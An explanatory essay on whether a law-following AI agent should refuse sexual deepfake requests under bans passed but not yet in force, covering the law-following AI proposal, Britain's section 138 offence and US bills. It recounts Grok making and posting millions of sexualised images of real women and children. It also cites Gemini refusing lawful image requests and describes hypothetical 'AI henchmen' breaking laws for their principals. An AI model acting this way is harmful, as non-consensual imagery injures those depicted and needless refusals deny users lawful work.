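# Should a law-following AI obey deepfake bans before they take effect?

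## Law-following AI and the steps by which conduct becomes a crime

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. In legal scholarship, a law-following AI is an agent that refuses to do what would be illegal for a human to do, even when its principal, the person or organisation it works for, orders it. This idea is harder to state for conduct that the law is about to forbid than for conduct it already plainly forbids. Sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act, often raise this difficulty because lawmakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union have proposed or passed bans that start at different times, and some may never start.

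Suppose that in December 2025 a user in England asks an image agent for a fake nude of a colleague. Parliament has already passed a law making it an offence to create such an image, but the offence is not yet in force. The agent can read the statute and see that no human in England yet has a duty under it. Whether the statute gives the agent a reason to refuse depends on what "following the law" means before an offence takes effect.

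### What the proposal asks

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) argues that developers should build agents that are loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. The paper focuses on agents far more capable than an image generator, able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though it concedes that a legal definition would have to cover less capable systems. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are also loyal but consider the law only for its consequences to their principals. Henchmen avoid crimes that would bring their principals a lawsuit or bad publicity, and commit others when their principals would benefit.

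That contrast fades after a ban has passed but before it takes effect. The new offence doesn't yet bind the law-following agent or expose the henchman's principal to a penalty. If the new statute were the only reason to refuse, both might hand over the picture, unless the law-following agent had been instructed to consider laws that are not yet in force.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), rather than asking agents to obey every law. They write that refraining from murder matters much more than refraining from jaywalking, and that a duty to obey every law could be too burdensome. Their priorities reflect their greatest worry, that an agent with government power would carry out an unlawful order that a human official might have refused. Because immunity rules often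 shield officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards, the agent itself has to be designed to refuse such orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also starts with government, and argues for checking that agents will obey the law before giving them state power. Customers will not necessarily demand law-following agents. *Law-Following AI* warns of a market for AI henchmen, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes the failure of an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible ways to make them safe.

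The article is more tentative about private uses and leaves open when a law-following requirement is justified for them. The December request is a private use, but it concerns a criminal offence with an identifiable victim, which makes it more central to criminal law than jaywalking. The proposal therefore probably covers it.

### Why law and not morality

O'Keefe and colleagues object to having an agent refuse requests based on moral values instead of the law, because somebody has to choose those values, and at present the developer does. Their example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse "1943 German soldiers" and refused to draw a "white couple" while it drew couples of other races. Critics saw this as a company imposing its staff's politics on lawful requests. Google called it a tuning error and said the model had become more cautious than intended.

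O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, name four advantages of law over morality as a constraint.

The law's first advantage over ethics is legitimacy. Elected legislatures make statutes, and in the American system a bill has to win over several bodies with different electorates before it becomes law, after which courts can still strike it down. The 2025 article concedes that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect but holds that in a republic no other single source of values has more. The second advantage is authoritativeness, meaning that lawyers broadly agree that the law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and decided cases. No list of moral principles is similarly recognized. The article's claim about precision is more modest. It admits that legal drafting is often vague but argues that a legal prohibition usually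 specifies what to avoid more exactly than a moral maxim does. The last advantage is resolvability, since the law has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning and ethics has none.

Law is still not a complete guide to conduct, and the article allows for agents that also reason morally. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider research field, calls compliance with law a "lower bound" that other methods should add to.

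Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, disputes how far the advantages go, because laws can lag behind social change and carry the biases of dominant groups. A further objection, which bears on timing, is that it is unclear whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that optimises for the letter will look for the nearest alternative that the wording allows. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what a rule is for, which takes the contestable moral reasoning that law was supposed to replace. The letter and spirit of a ban can conflict before it takes effect, since its wording forbids nothing yet but its purpose reflects Parliament's judgement that the conduct is wrong. However, Parliament also chose, or let a minister choose, when the prohibition should begin, and that choice has purposes of its own.

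### What the literature leaves open

O'Keefe and colleagues reject the older picture of law-abiding machines, in which programmers translate a fixed set of rules into code. Current systems can read statutes in ordinary language and search for the latest text, so O'Keefe and colleagues write in their introduction that they expect future agents to be capable of "tracking relevant changes to the law". An agent with that ability would know in December 2025 that Parliament had created the offence but that nobody had yet brought it into force. It would still have to decide whether to obey the ban. Similarly, an agent can know that a prohibition will be repealed next month without knowing whether to stop obeying it now.

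Part VI of the article (starting on page 123) lists ten research questions, ranging from how to define an AI agent to how governments could adopt law-following agents quickly. None is about proposed laws or laws that have passed but are not yet in force, though three come close.

Question 2 is which laws an agent should have to follow. The answer depends on how important the law is, with murder and jaywalking as contrasting examples, and its only remark about the future is that society will probably need new laws for AI agents. Question 4 is how an agent should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal. One candidate is to predict how a court would rule, much as American federal courts predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law. A court looking back at the December request would consider what the law forbade on that day, so predicting its ruling is different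 from predicting when a minister will bring an offence into force. Question 7 is how rigorously an agent should obey, which in the article means when it may do something that could turn out to be unlawful. The deepfake request raises the reverse problem of whether the agent may refuse something on legal grounds while it is still lawful.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. According to the workshop proceedings, they covered liability, automated legal reasoning, the standard of care for AI agents, machine mental states and the law of war, and they worried about the side effects of enforcing rules perfectly. Pending law does not appear in the proceedings.

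Kolt and colleagues come nearest to an answer, but theirs is ambiguous. They write that one attraction of law as a target is that it updates "automatically" as legislatures enact, amend and repeal. In Britain, however, a law can take effect months after it is enacted. If the target changes at enactment, the agent should refuse in December 2025. If it changes only when the duty begins, the new offence gives the agent no reason to refuse yet. Their table of design decisions covers jurisdiction, areas of law, method of interpretation, level of assurance and means of enforcement, but not a law's stage or start date. They do list the making of non-consensual intimate imagery among the unlawful activities that legally aligned systems would help to curb. That is fair as a general description, but it doesn't address when and where making such imagery becomes unlawful.

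### The grounding problem

A more basic difficulty is that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "Law-Grounding Problem". He quotes the Lawfare article he wrote with Ramakrishnan, which compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows or rocks to follow it, because no law applies to them.

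He describes two solutions. Under the "Actual Approach", legislatures would make AI agents "legal actors", entities with legal duties and possibly no rights. *Law-Following AI* proposes this solution, which is less unusual than it sounds. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts. These lack legal personality, but the law gives them a tax identity and their own pool of assets. It also lets claimants or regulators act against them, in the British case through a manager or trustee.

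The "Fictive Approach" needs no new legislation. It counts an AI agent's action as illegal if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe compares this to asking whether the conduct of a king who is immune from prosecution would be lawful without the immunity. Some American legislation already uses a similar test. Kolt and colleagues point out that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

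O'Keefe prefers actual duties to the fictive test, at least in some cases. Agents may soon act in ways no human could, for instance by copying themselves or talking to hundreds of people at once, and comparing them to a human then gives little guidance. The comparison fails altogether for a law that applies only to AI. But no legislature has yet given AI agents duties of their own, so a law-following agent must use the fictive test for now.

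The test works well enough for the December request, because humans can make fake nudes too. The agent asks whether a person in England who made this picture would commit an offence. The natural reading is that the law on the day the picture is made applies, but this is inferred from how criminal law works, and the proposal does not state it. The test needs a further adjustment for a ban on supplying deepfake software. Such a ban puts the duty on the supplier, and the user may be doing nothing unlawful, so the human in the comparison must be the supplier.

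### The stages of a ban

A ban passes through several stages, and people loosely call it "the law" at most of them.

1. Announcement. A government states that it will forbid something. There may be no legal text at all, and ministers can still narrow the plan or drop it.
2. Bill. A legislature has a text in front of it, which members can amend, delay or let die.
3. Passage. The legislature adopts the text. In Britain Royal Assent, a formal step, then turns the bill into an Act. Only a further Act, or a power that Parliament has delegated, can now change the wording, but the Act may still have no effect on the public.
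4. Commencement. A provision takes effect and people must obey it. In European Union law the equivalent moment is the date of application, which can fall months after a regulation has entered into force.
5. Secondary legislation. Ministers or agencies make detailed rules under powers in the Act. This often has to come before the fourth step, because some duties have no content until regulations supply it.
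6. Guidance. Regulators or prosecutors explain how they read the law. Guidance creates no offence, though it can shape what people do from day to day.

The four claimed advantages of law do not all arise at the same stage. Unlike an announcement, a statute that has been passed has a legislature's vote behind it and is among the sources that lawyers treat as authoritative. Precision may have to wait for the regulations. Resolvability comes last, because prosecutors cannot charge anyone under an offence before it takes effect, so courts get no cases in which to settle what its words cover.

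Section 4 of the Interpretation Act 1978 sets the British default for when legislation takes effect. A provision starts at the beginning of the day the Act names for it or, if the Act names none, at the beginning of the day of Royal Assent, which is strictly a few hours before the assent itself. There is therefore hardly any gap between passage and legal force unless Parliament writes one in.

Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* shows how elaborate they can be. Its general rule is that the Act starts on whatever day the Secretary of State appoints by regulations, and it sets no deadline for appointing one. A long series of exceptions follows:

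- Some provisions, such as sections 69 and 70, started on the day the Act passed.
- Sections 68, 181 and 183 started that day too, but only "for the purposes of making regulations". Ministers could begin writing rules under them while the public as yet owed nothing.
- Another group, including sections 83 and 96, starts two months after passage, counting from the day of passage itself.
- For certain provisions the Scottish Ministers choose the date in Scotland and the Department of Justice in Northern Ireland chooses it there. Section 140 waits for Northern Ireland's Department of Health.

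The Secretary of State's regulations may also make different provision for different purposes or areas. A section of the Crime and Policing Act can therefore be in force in England but not in Scotland, or in force only so that a minister can draft rules under it.

An agent can learn what conduct an offence covers from its wording. To learn whether the offence is in force yet, it must find the commencement section and any regulations made under it, then check whether the offence applies in the relevant place. The government's legislation website has notes on commencement, but it warns that its revised texts may not be fully up to date. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction, which they can query while they work. Such a database would mislead an agent if it held the text of statutes without their start dates.

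### Three policies for the gap

Suppose the agent has done this correctly and knows that the offence exists and has not started. It could follow any of three policies.

Under the in-force rule, a law-following AI refuses on legal grounds only what the law forbids at the time of the conduct. In December 2025, before the new offence commences, that offence gives the AI no reason to refuse to make the fake nude. From the start of the commencement day, it refuses the same request on legal grounds.

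An agent that complies early treats the conduct as forbidden before the law takes effect, so it refuses in December. Anyone who adopts this policy has to decide how early the agent should start. It could start when the law passes, relying on a finished text, or when a minister announces it, relying only on the minister's stated intention. The choice affects what the agent refuses and for how long.

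A staged rule gives a pending law more weight the nearer it is to taking effect. An announcement might count for almost nothing, a bill close to passage might decide a doubtful case, and an Act due to take effect next week might count nearly as much as one in force. The agent must then estimate how likely the law is to take effect, when, and in what form. *Law-Following AI* similarly suggests that agents might run some amount of legal risk, but that risk comes from doubt about whether an act is illegal now. An agent following a staged rule may be quite sure that the act is legal now and expect that to change.

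All three policies concern refusals based on the new law. An agent may also have an independent ground, meaning a reason to refuse that does not depend on the pending law. The harm to the colleague in the picture is one, and another law already in force or the developer's own policy could also qualify. With an independent ground, an agent that follows the in-force rule can refuse the December request as firmly as one that complies early, and an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which policy the agent follows.

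The policies still differ in the reasons an agent can truthfully give. If it tells the user in December that creating the picture is already a crime under the new offence, it misstates the law, however good its other reasons for refusing. The policies also differ in whether the agent refuses at all when the pending law is the only reason to do so.

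## Passed in 2025, in force in 2026: the British offence of creating intimate deepfakes

The provision behind the December request is section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which became law on 19 June 2025 and took effect 232 days later, on 6 February 2026. Between those dates Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, produced very large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, and ministers and lawyers disagreed about whether making such a picture was already a crime.

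### From amendment to Act

The government first planned to create the offence in a later crime and policing bill. On 28 January 2025 it told the House of Lords that it would use the data bill instead, according to *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament. On 5 February Lord Ponsonby, for the government, moved an amendment making it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without consent, a term that covers fakes that look like photographs or films. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), he told peers that prosecutors would not have to prove any further motive, because making the image violates a person's privacy whatever the purpose.

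Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer who had pressed for the law, wanted it to cover asking for an image as well as making one, and Hansard records her amendments to add this. The government conceded this but insisted on a fine as the maximum penalty, arguing that prosecutors could usually add other charges that carry prison sentences, such as threatening to share the image.

The penalty changed before the bill became law. The Act allows a prison sentence and makes requesting an intimate deepfake a separate offence. The description of the forbidden image hardly changed between February and June, so somebody who obeyed the February draft would have avoided roughly the conduct that the Act bans.

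Section 138 could not take effect until a minister made regulations. The government's plans for commencement, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, described four stages and gave examples of what would start in each. Section 138 was not among the examples, though the government warned that the list was incomplete. On 2 July, a peer asked when the section would take effect. Two weeks later, the Ministry of Justice replied in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025) that regulations would bring it into force "in due course".

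The notes to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* list the parts of the Act that took effect before section 138. Sections 134 to 137 took effect on 20 August 2025, and by December ministers had made four sets of commencement regulations, none of which included section 138. An agent that checked only whether "the Act" was in force would have got the December request wrong.

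### What the two offences cover

Section 138 adds new sections to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, creating offences under the law of England and Wales. Under section 66E, it is an offence to intentionally create a purported intimate image of someone without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes the person consents. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person and appear to show an adult in an "intimate state".

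Parliament took the definition of an intimate state from the older offences of sharing intimate images. It covers sexual acts, use of a toilet, and genitals, buttocks or breasts that are bare or covered only by underwear. It excludes what people ordinarily see in public, except breastfeeding, which it covers. A fake of someone in ordinary swimwear may therefore fall outside the offence, even though a fake of someone in underwear falls within it. Section 66E also excludes edits to a real photograph, such as brightening it, that expose nothing new and add nobody new.

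A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, and ministers must publish a review of that defence within two years of commencement. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term rises to 51 weeks for offences committed after section 281(5) of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 comes into force. That provision was still not in force in 2025, more than 21 years after Parliament passed it, so enactment does not mean that a provision will soon take effect.

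Section 66F makes it an offence to request such an image, with similar rules on consent and the same defence. The request can be general or specific, and accepting an offer to make an image can count as a request. The offence applies even if nobody makes the image, and no matter where the person who was asked is.

A private prompt to an AI system does not clearly fit these words. Section 66F concerns requests directed or available to "persons", and software is not a person, so a prosecutor might more naturally charge the user with creating the image and treat the system as a tool. The fictive test, which puts a human in the agent's place, gives a simpler answer. An illustrator who took the December commission after the law took effect would commit the creating offence, and the client would commit the requesting offence.

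### What was already a crime in December

Sharing a fake had been a crime for nearly two years by then. Section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* added the sharing offences to the Sexual Offences Act as section 66B, and they took effect on 31 January 2024. They cover deepfakes because they apply to a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state. The basic offence is sharing without consent or a reasonable belief in it. Sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, sharing for sexual gratification, and threatening to share each carry up to two years in prison. Making an indecent image of anyone under 18 was already a separate offence.

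The definition of sharing may cover the agent as well as the user. A person shares a picture if he or she "gives or shows it to another person" by any means. An illustrator who drew the colleague in December broke no law by drawing her. But giving the client the picture without the colleague's consent was, on a plain reading, already an offence, and a more serious one if the illustrator did it for the client's sexual gratification. Under the fictive test, an agent that followed the in-force rule would then have to refuse the December request on legal grounds.

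A court could reject this reading. The Act exempts the provider of an internet service through which someone shares a picture, and this may protect a company that runs an image generator. A court might also treat the agent as the user's tool, in which case nobody shares the picture until the user shows it to someone else. In *Grok around and find out. Or not*, an article from that January, the barrister Peykova (2026) described creating a sexually explicit deepfake as "currently legal" and did not discuss delivery to the person who ordered it.

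### The Grok images

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public X account to alter photographs of real women and children to undress or sexualise them, and the account posted the results publicly. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

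Conger and colleagues took their counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find pictures containing women and another to detect whether the pictures were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. By their estimate, which they call conservative, at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

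The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows the calculations. The group classed 12,995 of the images, about 65 per cent, as sexualised, and so estimated that roughly three million of the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made were sexualised. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 overall. Because the estimate for children is based on so few images, chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

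The group reached the larger total partly because it counted men and children as well as women and included swimwear in its definition of a sexualised image. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) put 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images in a different category, "minimal attire". All the estimates indicate that the scale was enormous, but none is a count of offences, because the researchers did not apply the statutory definition of an intimate state, could not check consent for each image, and included requests from users worldwide.

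On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would stop altering photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues say this applied to everyone, but the news agency AP reported a block in places where such images are illegal. By 22 January the account was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still dressing women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

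TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal* quotes Musk as saying the same week that Grok's operating principle is "to obey the laws of any given country or state". That is close to the in-force rule. Creating a sexual fake of an adult was not yet an offence in England, so the principle, taken literally, gave Grok no reason under section 138 to refuse an English user until 6 February. This mattered most in the private app, because a user who kept the picture to himself might never commit a sharing offence.

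### Why the offence took so long to start

On 12 January Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised the House of Commons that the government would bring the offences of creating and requesting intimate deepfakes into force that week. Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, signed the regulations on 15 January, which set 6 February as the start date.

Baroness Levitt, another justice minister, explained the delay four days later in a written answer, *Intimate Image Abuse* (Levitt, 2026). She said that leaving commencement to regulations gives the government time to manage the effects on the criminal justice system and prepare to operate the law. The last 21 days of the delay, between signature and commencement, were standard practice for new criminal offences.

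Critics had heard no good reason for the earlier seven-month delay. In the Lords debate of 14 January (Hansard, 2026), Lord Clement-Jones asked why ministers had waited "until women and children were victimised on an industrial scale" to use a power they had held for months. Baroness Owen said that she and survivors had been asking them to use it since Royal Assent. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026) welcomed the offence on the day it took effect but said that the delay had harmed many women and girls. Ronson and Grewal, lawyers at Corker Binning, thought political hesitation was the most plausible explanation for the delay, because British AI policy had prioritised growth and light regulation.

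Levitt's reasons would apply to almost any new offence. She did not name a system the police had to build or training prosecutors had to finish. The regulations, which in July were still coming "in due course", were ready three days after Kendall promised them. Preparations may have been complete by then, but Levitt did not say so. Ronson and Grewal's explanation is also a guess, and it does not fit well with the government's decision in January 2025 to move the offence into an earlier bill.

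### The argument from legal certainty

The main objection to early compliance is that people should be able to rely on the law as it stands. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not an offence when they did it. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued more broadly in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that law governs people by giving them rules to follow. He concluded that the rules must be public and clear, and must generally apply to future conduct, because a rule cannot guide what people have already done.

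Section 138 passes Fuller's test. Parliament published the text in June 2025 and left the start date to a minister. Anyone in England who read both the offence and the commencement section in December could tell that making the image was not yet a crime. Defenders of the in-force rule can say that the start date is as much a part of the law as the description of the offence. A developer whose agent applies the ban early replaces the minister's date with its own, and another developer may choose a different one.

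However, Article 7 limits what the state may do to people, and an AI agent's refusal is not a punishment, since the user is not convicted or fined. A human illustrator could have turned down the same commission. Article 7 does restrict prosecutors. They can bring a charge up to three years after the offence, so a court may hear cases from 2026 as late as 2029, but they cannot charge someone under section 66E for making a picture in December 2025, because that was not yet an offence under the section.

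Refusal is still somewhat like a ban, because it removes an option that the law leaves open. One agent's refusal has little effect when others will make the image. But if most image-making passes through a few systems and all of them refuse, users face something close to a ban before the legal one takes effect.

How much this matters depends on why the option is still open. Some delays are meant to help the people the law will bind, for instance by giving a business time to redesign a product or sell its stock. An agent that refused to help during such a delay would deny them a benefit the legislature intended. Levitt instead cited the readiness of the criminal justice system, and did not suggest that people needed more time to make intimate deepfakes. Refusing in December therefore did not defeat any purpose she gave for the delay.

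Supporters of early compliance can add that the offence was foreseeable. In *SW v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Article 7 when English courts convicted a man of raping his wife, although an old rule had given husbands immunity. Judges had been narrowing that rule, and he could have foreseen that it would no longer protect him. By December 2025 a user could also foresee the deepfake offence, and could hardly claim to be surprised by a refusal. But that case concerned judges developing the law gradually. No English judge could have brought section 138 into force early, because Parliament had left its start date to a minister. Foreseeability therefore weakens the user's complaint about a refusal, but it doesn't make the act illegal before the section takes effect.

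Legal certainty is therefore a good argument against treating section 138 as binding in December, but a much weaker one against refusing for another reason.

### The December request under the three policies

The table shows whether section 138 alone would lead an agent to refuse a request for a fake nude of a colleague. In the table, early compliance begins at Royal Assent.

| Date of request | In-force rule | Early compliance | Staged rule |
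|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025, bill in Parliament | No | No | Little weight |
| 15 December 2025, Act passed, no start date | No | Yes | Some weight, hard to set |
| 20 January 2026, start date 17 days away | No | Yes | Heavy weight |
| 6 February 2026, offence in force | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The in-force rule is the easiest to apply, because the agent needs only the commencement regulations and the date. Its weakness is that it looks arbitrary from outside. The colleague suffers the same injury on 5 February as on 6 February, but section 138 gives the agent a reason to refuse only from the 6th.

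An agent has other grounds for refusing to make intimate deepfakes, and these remove most of that awkwardness. In a letter on the day she signed the regulations, Davies-Jones wrote that making such images, and the fear that someone may share them, can cause "profound and lasting harm". The agent may also be able to rely on its developer's own rules and on the sharing offence, if delivering an image to the user counts as sharing. Civil law is a less certain ground. Peykova lists possible claims, including harassment, data protection and misuse of private information, but warns that the position on deepfakes is unsettled. Misuse of private information appears to require that someone has used the image, for example by publishing it.

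Early compliance would have done little damage here. Parliament had settled the text, the offence came into force within eight months, and hardly anybody would defend the lawful option that the agent removed. But an agent could not have known in June that the offence would start so soon, and the 2003 provision that was not brought into force shows that a prompt start cannot be assumed. Early compliance would have lasted a full year if it began with the debate of 5 February 2025, but about three weeks if it began when the regulations were signed.

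The December request is the hardest case for the staged rule. An agent weighing section 138 by how close it was to commencement had no date to use, only the ministry's "in due course". Within a month the Grok images had caused an uproar, Kendall had promised commencement and Davies-Jones had signed the regulations. The weight of section 138 would have risen steeply over those weeks, and the agent's answer would have shifted with the government's political difficulties, although nothing about the picture or the colleague had changed.

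### Telling the user what the law is

An agent that refuses in December could easily tell the user, wrongly, that making the picture is already a crime, as two ministers and a trade publication did the following month. On 12 January, Kendall told the Commons that anyone who made such images, or tried to, was "committing a criminal offence", according to Hansard. For images of adults, this became true 25 days later. On 14 January Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the Lords that people should go to the police if someone had "created or shared" intimate images of them, since these were serious criminal offences. Sharing was already an offence, but the offence of creating a fake of an adult had not yet come into force. Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026) reported in the same week that the Act had "made it a criminal offense" to create such images.

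Other accounts from that week were accurate. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, Davies-Jones (2026) described what the provisions would do "once in force". An agent that searched the web in mid-January would have found both versions, and the wrong one came from a cabinet minister. The regulations determine whether the provisions are in force, so an agent should rely on them over any speech or article about them.

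The agent can try to deter the user without falsely telling him that making the picture is already illegal. It can say that it will not make the picture because of the harm to his colleague, that sharing such a picture is already a crime which can carry up to two years in prison, and that Parliament has passed a law against creating one, which is not yet in force. A false warning may deter some users who would look for another tool if they knew the offence had not started. But if the user checks the start date, he has a reason to doubt the warning about sharing as well.

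Accuracy also matters to the person in the picture. Suppose the colleague learns in March 2026 that someone made a fake of her the previous December, and asks an agent whether she can report a crime. If the agent considers only the law in March, it will tell her that creating the image was an offence, and she may go to the police with a complaint they cannot pursue on that basis. A better answer is that section 66E does not cover making the image in December, but that the maker may have committed an offence if he showed it to anyone or threatened to.

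## Bills that may never pass: deepfake proposals in the United States Congress

An American who asks an agent for a fake nude of a colleague in December 2026 is in a different legal position from the English user a year earlier, when Parliament had already passed section 138 and only the start date was missing. In the United States, the main federal statute on sexual deepfakes covers publishing them. The proposals that would go further are still bills, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

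### What federal law already forbids

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person through an online service. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must prove that she did not consent to publication and that the publisher either intended or caused harm. The image must also show something she had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Threatening to publish a fake is a separate offence.

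These offences took effect when the law was signed. Platforms had another year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a process for removing reported images within 48 hours. Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026) said in January that the whole law "takes effect in May", although its criminal provisions had already been in force for almost eight months. An agent relying on that article would have told a user that publishing a fake was not yet a federal crime.

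None of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offences covers making, requesting or keeping a fake, or supplying the software. The first conviction followed the guilty plea of an Ohio man who used AI to create and distribute intimate images, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*. Creating the images would not have been enough to convict him under the Act.

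It is also unclear whether an agent "publishes" a picture by giving it to the user who requested it. The Congressional Research Service notes in its analysis for Congress, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), that the Act does not define the word. A court using the dictionary meaning could decide that emailing an image to one person is not publishing it, although a federal court once took a broader view in a case about Twitter's direct messages. If the word is ambiguous, a court may adopt the reading that favours the defendant. The British sharing offence can cover a single recipient, so it is a much firmer ground for refusing to deliver such an image.

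The American definition of an intimate image is also narrower than the British one. Lawyers told CyberScoop that the Act would clearly cover nudes but might not cover someone in a bikini, because the federal definition depends on uncovered genitals and similar details. A fake of a colleague in her underwear could therefore be an offence in England but not a federal crime in the United States.

State law fills some of these gaps. Thirty states had laws that explicitly cover sexual deepfakes, according to *Senator Young, Colleagues Reintroduce Bill to Protect Victims of Deepfake Revenge Porn*, a press release that Giant FM carried in 2025. An agent following the in-force rule must obey these laws too, so it cannot call the December request lawful until it knows where the user is. Some states may go further than Congress has. In 2026 the Minnesota House voted 132 to 1 for a ban on nudification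 tools, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 (CBS News, *Minnesota House passes bill banning "nudification technology"*). The federal bills matter most to an agent when state law does not cover the request.

### A criminal bill with four versions

Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, has been trying for several years to make disclosing intimate deepfakes a federal crime through the *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act*. The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists versions from the 2021–22 Congress and from both chambers of the next one. Morelle's May 2023 bill had 58 cosponsors, only four of them Republicans, according to ProPublica, and it never got past the House Judiciary Committee. On 6 March 2025 he and Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 1941, which went to the same committee. In June 2026 Congress Docket still listed that referral as the bill's last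 action.

Under H.R. 1941 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), anyone who disclosed an intimate deepfake, or threatened to, would face up to two years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant meant to harass, annoy, threaten or alarm the person depicted or to damage her finances or reputation, or that the defendant knew of or recklessly disregarded the harm that disclosure would cause. The maximum would rise to ten years if the image could reasonably be expected to affect an official proceeding, including an election, or to facilitate violence. The bill would also let the person depicted sue.

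An agent that obeyed this bill early would change its behaviour less than the bill's title suggests, because creating a deepfake would still not be an offence. The practical difference is in how the agent would handle private transfers. The bill takes its definition of "disclose" from a 2022 federal law, which includes transferring an image and making it accessible, so sending a fake to one person could count as disclosure. An agent might then have to refuse to deliver the picture to its own user if it knew that doing so would harm the colleague.

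An agent that complied early could also impose formalities that no federal statute requires. For the civil claim, H.R. 1941 recognises consent to disclosure only in a signed, plain-language agreement that includes a general description of the image. An actor who agreed by text message to the release of a digitally altered nude scene would not have consented under the bill, so an agent obeying it would have to hold back the scene until she signed such an agreement.

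Two bills from July 2026 take other approaches. The *PROTECT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from the Utah Republican Mike Lee, would regulate the uploading of pornographic images to online platforms. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop federal agencies from using certain AI models. Neither bill targets a private user who makes a picture and keeps it.

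### The DEFIANCE Act and the right to sue

The DEFIANCE Act, the proposal with the most support, would let victims sue but would not create a crime. The National Association of Attorneys General explains in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* that the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no express right to sue, and that it is unsettled whether the 2022 law allowing suits over real intimate images also covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would settle that question. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, a successful claimant could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue from the date they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

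Accounts of the bill differ on whether a victim could sue someone who made a deepfake without intending to disclose it, the point that matters most for the December request. Semblen, which cites the text the Senate passed, says a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made a deepfake without consent. Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026) says that a claim over production would also require an intent to disclose the image. On Roll Call's account, a victim could not sue a user for producing a picture he made only for himself. An agent complying early would have to settle this from the bill's wording, without any court decisions to guide it.

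| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | H.R. 1941 | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a fake | No | No | Yes, but accounts differ on whether intent to share is needed |
| Sending it to one person | Unclear | Yes, with the required intent or knowledge | Yes |
| Publishing it | Yes, if harm is intended or caused | Yes, with the required intent or knowledge | Yes |
| Supplying the software | No | No | No |
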